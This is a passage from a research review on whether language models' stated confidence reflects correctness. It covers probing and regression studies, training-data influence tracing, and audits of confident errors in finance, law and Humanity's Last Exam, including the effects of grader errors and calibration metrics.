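A gap like this is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and abstains whenever its confidence is 50%. Its confidence predicts whether it abstains with an AUROC of 1, but predicts whether its answers are correct with an AUROC of only 0.74 (author's arithmetic). That gap of 0.26 is as large as any in the study, even though the model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness.

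Kumaran addresses this objection with a regression. For each model and dataset, he predicts the stated confidence $c_i$ from the token probability $t_i$, after calibrating it on other questions, and keeps the part that the regression can't predict:

$$r_i=c_i-(\hat a+\hat b\,t_i)$$

The remainder $r_i$ predicted abstention in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence is therefore not just a noisy version of the evidence in the token probability, because then $r_i$ would be noise and predict nothing. The part of token probability that remained after removing stated confidence predicted both correctness and abstention, with median AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63.

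This helps to interpret the caching study, which also used Gemma 3 27B and found that stated confidence contained information that token probability lacked. Here, that extra information was about whether the model would stand by its answer and was almost no help in judging whether the answer was right.

Confidence stated as a label added the most to predictions of abstention for the two Gemma models, while confidence stated as a number added the most for GPT-4o and Qwen. Gemma 4's numbers were useless on MMLU-Pro because more than 98% of them were 100.

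Kumaran's 16 cases, which covered four reasoning models on four datasets, mostly followed the same pattern. But stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where he could compare them. For Qwen3-235B with reasoning on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and token probability had 0.54. This fits the earlier finding that token probability after reasoning mostly reflects the conclusion the model has already reached. Gemini 3 Flash was a partial exception, because its confidence on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro was related about equally to the choice and to correctness.

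The same preference appeared inside Gemma 4. A probe at the token just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, even though the model had not yet read anything about abstaining. Another probe at the same token predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along the part of the confidence pattern unrelated to token probability changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran couldn't usefully repeat this steering test in Gemma 3 because the patterns for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

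Kumaran interprets stated confidence as readiness to commit to an answer. Alternatively, confidence and abstention may both respond to how hard a question sounds. Kumaran controlled for difficulty on SimpleQA, using GPT-4o's success rate over 20 attempts, and the result hardly changed. But success rate measures how hard a question actually is, so this control doesn't rule out a model that hedges whenever it sees technical language. A probe at the end of the question predicted the choice with an AUROC of only 0.68, which suggests that most of the signal forms later. However, the model hasn't read the answer options at that point, so some of the later increase may come from reading them.

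### Tracing confidence statements to training text

A model might also learn how people express confidence without learning when it is justified. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for signs of this in OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the model's reply.

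They then estimated how much each training text $d$ influenced the confidence statement:

$$\text{influence}(d)=\cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(d),\;\nabla\ell(q,a,p,c)\bigr)$$

Each gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which learning a text would change the numbers that represent the model's input words. One gradient is for the training text, and the other is for the question $q$, answer $a$, confidence request $p$ and stated confidence $c$ together. If the two directions are similar, the training text counts as influential.

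The researchers compared every text about the content with every text about confidence to see which had more influence on the model's stated confidence. For OLMo2-13B, the content text had more influence in about 44% of comparisons (a win-to-loss ratio of 0.78). For the two smaller models, OLMo2-7B and OLMo-7B, it had more influence in about 59% and 54% (ratios of 1.42 and 1.16). The percentages are calculated here from the ratios, ignoring ties. In one example, a question about the genre of Foxy Brown, the texts that most influenced OLMo-7B's confidence were about confidence and had nothing to do with the question.

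*Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis by this study's first author, draws on the study to make a broader claim, that models may learn to express confidence from "linguistic patterns rather than from content-based evidence". Xia also led the work on robustness, stability and sensitivity described earlier. The study supports the claim only tentatively, because just one of the three models had a ratio below 1, and even for that model the content texts had the higher average influence.

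The measure also can't reveal much about where stated confidence comes from, because leaving that confidence out of the calculation barely changed the ratios, which were then 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. The researchers treat this as a sign that the method is robust, but the method may mostly measure which training texts resemble the rest of the prompt. The search also relied on shared words, so it would miss a relevant text that used different ones. The researchers call the method an initial step.

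### What this adds to the question of improvement

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models without calibration training, so it describes models as they are before such training. They already have an internal signal that affects their stated confidence, and in several of them this signal is more closely related to whether the model keeps its answer than to whether the answer is correct. Training could bring stated confidence closer to accuracy by rescaling this signal, without improving the model's ability to notice its errors.

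The tracing study compared several stages of ordinary training, none of which was designed to improve calibration. Later stages increased the share of influence that came from content in some models but not in others.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares a model's activations before and after calibration training. Training a model to state its confidence changed its internal representations little, and the paper concludes that this training "sharpens and organizes" the existing signal. Training it to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning changed the later layers much more. The paper also includes patching experiments but calls their results suggestive, because the experiments changed the activations at only one token.

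Small internal changes don't show what the sharpened signal measures, because a general drop in confidence and better use of real information about errors could both leave most activations unchanged. Researchers could distinguish the two by running the substitution test on the same model before and after calibration training, using a random sample of its errors. If the model had learned to recognise wrong answers, substituting the true answer should raise its confidence more often than before, but substituting a plausible wrong answer should not.

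They could also repeat Kumaran's regression and check whether the part of stated confidence that token probability can't predict has started to predict correctness. That result alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that had learned which topics it does badly on could produce it too. The substitution test rules this out because it keeps the topic the same.

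## How confident models are when they are wrong

Wrong answers with high confidence figures are the most dangerous case for people who use a released model. Several audits from 2026 measure how often current models give them. Their headline results range from 7% to 72%, partly because they divide by different totals.

### Ways to count confident errors

Wrong-answer confidence is the confidence a model states on the answers it gets wrong, and the simplest measure is its average. Other measures count the wrong answers at or above a threshold, such as 80%. Let $N$ be the number of answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones, $H$ the number of highly confident ones, and $W_H$ the number that are both wrong and highly confident. An audit can then report any of three shares:

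$$\frac{W_H}{W},\qquad\frac{W_H}{N},\qquad\frac{W_H}{H}$$

$W_H/W$ is the share of errors that the model made with high confidence. An operator can use $W_H/N$ to estimate how many confident errors to expect per hundred questions. $W_H/H$ matters most to a reader who has just received a confident answer, because it is the chance that such an answer is wrong.

The table gives these measures for the three models from the earlier example, with a threshold of 80% (author's arithmetic).

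| | Mean confidence, wrong / right answers | $W_H/W$ | $W_H/N$ | $W_H/H$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Model B | 0.375 / 0.75 | 12.5% | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Model C | 0.25 / 0.83 | 7.5% | 3% | 6% | 0 |
| Model B, all confidence halved | 0.19 / 0.375 | 0% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

Model A has the highest average confidence on its errors, but none of them count as confident errors because its confidence never goes above 60%. If the threshold were 50%, all of them would count.

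All three models are perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't require low confidence on wrong answers. Among a calibrated model's answers at confidence $c$, a share $1-c$ are wrong. Averaging over all its answers gives

$$\text{mean wrong-answer confidence}=\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{share of answers that are wrong}}$$

For B, this is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. This ratio depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well it sorts its answers. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it makes all its errors with high confidence, so an audit that reported only $W_H/W$ would give it the worst possible result.

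A model can also easily lower its confidence on wrong answers by lowering its confidence on every answer. If B halved all its confidence figures, its average on wrong answers would drop to 0.19, below C's, and its confident errors would disappear. But it would be badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.30, and it would rank its answers exactly as before. A fall in wrong-answer confidence after training is therefore evidence of better error detection only if confidence on right answers stays about as high and calibration doesn't get worse.

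### Six laboratories' models in a data room

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model from each of six laboratories on the work of a junior financial analyst. Each model answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of filings, credit memos and committee minutes, which it searched with ordinary command-line tools. For each question, it had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it relied on. Each model tried each question three times with only the relevant documents available, and three times with those documents mixed in with the rest.

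In the buried condition, the models gave 181 wrong answers, 167 of them with a readable confidence. The stated confidence was 80 or more on 120 of those 167 (72%) and below 50 on 15. The next table breaks this down by model (author's calculations from the published confidence bands).

| | Wrong answers with a confidence | Stated at 80 or more | Stated at 90 or more | Answers at 90 or more: mean confidence / accuracy |
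|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 92% | 85% | 98% / 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 78% | 39% | 94% / 89% |
| GLM-5.3 | 23 | 70% | 30% | 93% / 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 32 | 47% | 16% | 94% / 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 71% | 68% | 99% / 80% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 32 | 78% | 69% | 97% / 78% |
| All six | 167 | 72% | 51% | 96% / 85% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 80 to 90 lowers the overall share from 72% to 51% and cuts it by at least half for three of the models. Changing the denominator has a larger effect. The same 120 confident errors make up 16% of all 737 answers and 18% of the 659 answers that the models gave with a confidence of 80 or more (author's arithmetic).

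Even a calibrated model would have got about 35 of those 659 answers wrong, since their average confidence was 95%. The grader marked 120 wrong. Most of the excess came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Muse Spark. GLM and Qwen were close to calibrated in the top band. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 41 questions, with three related attempts at each, and Sánchez declines to rank the models.

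Burying the documents also works as a small shifted test, because the questions stay the same while the task gets harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, but its average confidence only fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 87% to 74% and its average confidence from 92% to 85%, and all ten of the answers it gave with below 60% confidence were wrong. But Qwen also made more than twice as many tool calls when the documents were buried, so its confidence may have fallen because the searches were longer, not because it detected flaws in its answers.

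No model declined to answer, but the audit gave no credit for declining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to earlier work showing that most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model abstained on the questions it was unsure of, its remaining errors would be mostly confident, so $W_H/W$ would rise even though its users were better off. $W_H/N$ would not rise in this case.

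### When the grader is wrong

Sánchez's grader marked some correct answers wrong. It accepted an answer only if it contained the expected text or number in one of the listed forms, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the answer key listed only "$8.4 million", or a company's legal name when the key listed only its stock-market ticker.

Sánchez reviewed 84 answers without knowing which model had given them or how the grader had marked them. A second, automated grader agreed with the original on 39 of these, and Sánchez confirmed all 39 verdicts. The second grader had changed the mark from wrong to right on 34 others, and he agreed with 30 of those changes. Two of the 41 questions had answer keys that conflicted with their source documents. A third key required a detail that the question didn't ask for, and only three of the six models happened to supply it.

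Under a provisional rescoring, the share of wrong answers stated with confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%. That drop implies that roughly 70 or more of the 120 confident errors were removed from the count (author's arithmetic). The 50% isn't final either, because much of the rescoring was automated and the automated grader was sometimes too lenient. Sánchez warns against quoting either figure without saying which scoring it comes from. It seems safe to conclude that many confident errors remain, but their share is still uncertain.

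As models improve, right answers that the grader mistakenly rejects make up a larger share of the reported errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 950 are right. If the grader rejects all 50 wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, it reports about 98 errors, and nearly half of them are right answers (author's arithmetic). The model then appears overconfident by about 5 percentage points, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

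*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found errors on this scale in TriviaQA, a well-known benchmark. On 100 questions, automatic matching marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers and 12 of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong. A manual check found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were right, and one disputed question was dropped for both models. One answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The check covered just the answers marked wrong, so it could only raise measured accuracy.

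Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, DeepSeek wrote 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each, and Claude compared them with Wikipedia. Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted, but a manual check confirmed only five of those verdicts. Without that check, 15 claims that were true or undecided would have been counted as false. Average confidence was 83% on the five false claims and 92% on the supported ones, but five claims are far too few for a reliable average.

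### Confident errors about the law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, audited three services in the form an ordinary user in India would find them: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 on its website, Perplexity's free search engine, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They wrote 60 contract law cases, ten of which depended on a 2018 change to the rules for enforcing contracts. They asked each system to act as a senior jurist equal to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict, the legal authority for it, and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

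Their high-confidence error rate is $W_H/N$, the share of all 60 cases in which the verdict was wrong and the confidence was at least 9. The last column gives $W_H/W$ for comparison (author's arithmetic).

| | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Share of all cases | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
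| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |

ChatGPT's rate of 6.7% is low compared with the 72% from the data room, mostly because its accuracy was 88%. More than half of its errors were highly confident, and its average confidence of 9.4 was the highest of the three. Meta AI had an average confidence of 9.1 and an accuracy of 68%, and its confidence was 9 or 10 in every error.

The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for the error rates of ChatGPT (about 3–16%) and Perplexity (about 8–26%) overlap (author's arithmetic). The prompt may also have raised confidence by demanding a definitive verdict from a supreme judge, as John and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most where the law is unsettled. In one case, Meta AI treated a question as settled, with 10/10 confidence, although the Supreme Court had recalled the ruling that seemed to settle it. The ideal reply would have mentioned the uncertainty,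 but demanding a definitive verdict discourages that.

In an older study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer exam questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing how sure they were. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong, $W_H/H$, is the share that matters to someone reading a confident answer. It was 15% for GPT-4o and 39% and 49% for the two Llama 3.1 models. For the Llama models, answers with strong phrases were about as accurate as answers with weak ones, so readers could learn almost nothing from the phrase about whether an answer was right.

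Rathi and colleagues also asked bilingual volunteers whether they would rely on such answers or look it up. The volunteers relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. Multiplying this by GPT-4o's error rate gives an almost 10% chance that a reader relies on a wrong but certain-sounding answer. This estimate is rough because the volunteers saw hard geography questions, while the error rates come from an exam on other subjects.

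### Different estimates of confidence on the same reasoning

For reasoning models, the result of an audit can also depend on how it estimates confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated internal confidence at each step of the reasoning in three ways:

- DeepConf measures how strongly the model's token probabilities favour a few words over the alternatives.
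- RCC combines token probabilities with the model's internal state and carries doubt from earlier steps forward.
- Resampling has the model continue ten times from the same point and counts how often the new text is consistent with the original step.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the open model QwQ-32B was right only 11% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.82 with RCC, 0.70 with resampling and 0.61 with DeepConf. Since nearly all its answers were wrong, its average confidence on wrong answers must have been at least 0.80 with RCC and at most 0.68 with DeepConf, whatever its confidence on the few right answers (author's arithmetic).

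The choice of estimate can also change which model appears more confident. On the same questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average confidence of 0.71 with RCC and 0.73 with DeepConf, so it was more confident than QwQ by one estimate and less confident by the other.

The methods give different confidence levels partly because of their scales. A DeepConf score isn't a probability of being right, and the researchers divide it by 8 to fit it between 0 and 1. All three methods also rate the reasoning steps instead of the final answer. The study mainly tested whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, and that result also depended on the estimate. Across reasoning traces, assertive wording correlated with confidence at 0.63 using DeepConf but only 0.10 using resampling. An audit would therefore ideally report more than one estimate.

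### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is unusual among major benchmarks because its official leaderboard has a column for calibration. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, calculates it from the confidence that models state. It uses the root mean square calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs, also adopts:

$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,(\text{acc}_k-\text{conf}_k)^2}$$

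This is ECE with squared gaps, so large gaps count for more. The most recent scores seem to be from 18 February 2026, as reproduced in a copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is this report's own sum of the two scores.

| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
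| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Newer models have much lower calibration errors, but this may come entirely from their higher accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 85 when its accuracy is 5%, and 45 when its accuracy is 45%. It has become no better at recognising its errors, and its accuracy and calibration error add up to 90 both times. In the table, these sums all lie between 80 and 96, so each row could have come from a model that always stated the same confidence, somewhere in that range. The scores don't prove that the models behaved this way, and publishing AUROC as well would help to settle whether they did.

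Faulty answer keys also inflate these errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the benchmark and tested models on both versions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases calibration error fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the model's confidence had hardly changed and many of the confident answers marked wrong had been right.

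Other reviewers have found wrong answers in the answer key for particular subjects. According to the Wikipedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

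Accuracy has risen since February. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of about 35 points, so an even lower error for the newest models would not by itself be evidence of better self-knowledge.

None of these calibration scores comes from the models' developers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the developers' reports and system cards and found no calibration scores, though they may have missed isolated cases, and their review doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a new release is better calibrated than the last currently has to rely on outside evaluations.

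### Tests with low or useful confidence

Models are underconfident on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on a mix that included questions nobody could know the answer to. On these, models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, even when they were right far more often. Judged only by their confidence when wrong, the models would look excellent on these questions, although they were underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the 15, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%. A single human tester was less accurate, at 70.5%, but had a Brier score of 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

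Confidence estimates can also be far too high and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.09 that a constant estimate of 10% would have scored (author's arithmetic). According to the paper, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof. Its estimates averaged about 61% on the conjectures it failed to settle and about 70% on those it settled (author's estimate from the published bands). Its AUROC was still 0.714, so a mathematician could have used the order of the estimates, though not their values, to decide which conjectures to try first.

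### Comparing one release with the next

Unlike most training studies, audits like these cover current commercial models, and some test them on realistic work with real tools or in the same app that customers use. But they don't compare the same model before and after calibration training, so they can't show whether such training taught the model to recognise its errors.

Comparing the average wrong-answer confidence of an old and a new release can mislead even when the audit is sound. Suppose an update to model B corrects 300 of its 350 errors on hard questions without changing any of its confidence figures. That leaves 50 errors on easy questions at 90% confidence and 50 on hard questions at 30%, so the average rises from 37.5% to 60% (author's arithmetic). The updated model looks more overconfident because the update removed only low-confidence errors.

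To compare how confident two releases are when they are wrong, auditors can run both on the same questions and compare confidence on those that both get wrong. They should report newly corrected and newly introduced errors separately, along with confidence on right answers. They also need to keep the prompt fixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved the reported confidence across an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the same answers.

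The comparison requires the old release, which isn't always available. WhatsApp didn't reveal which model was behind Meta AI, so nobody can repeat that part of the legal study on the same system. A developer can keep its old models and could run the comparison before each release. To catch grading errors, people who don't know which release gave an answer should check a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. Sánchez's review checked 25 answers that the grader had passed and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-pass rate of up to about 13%.
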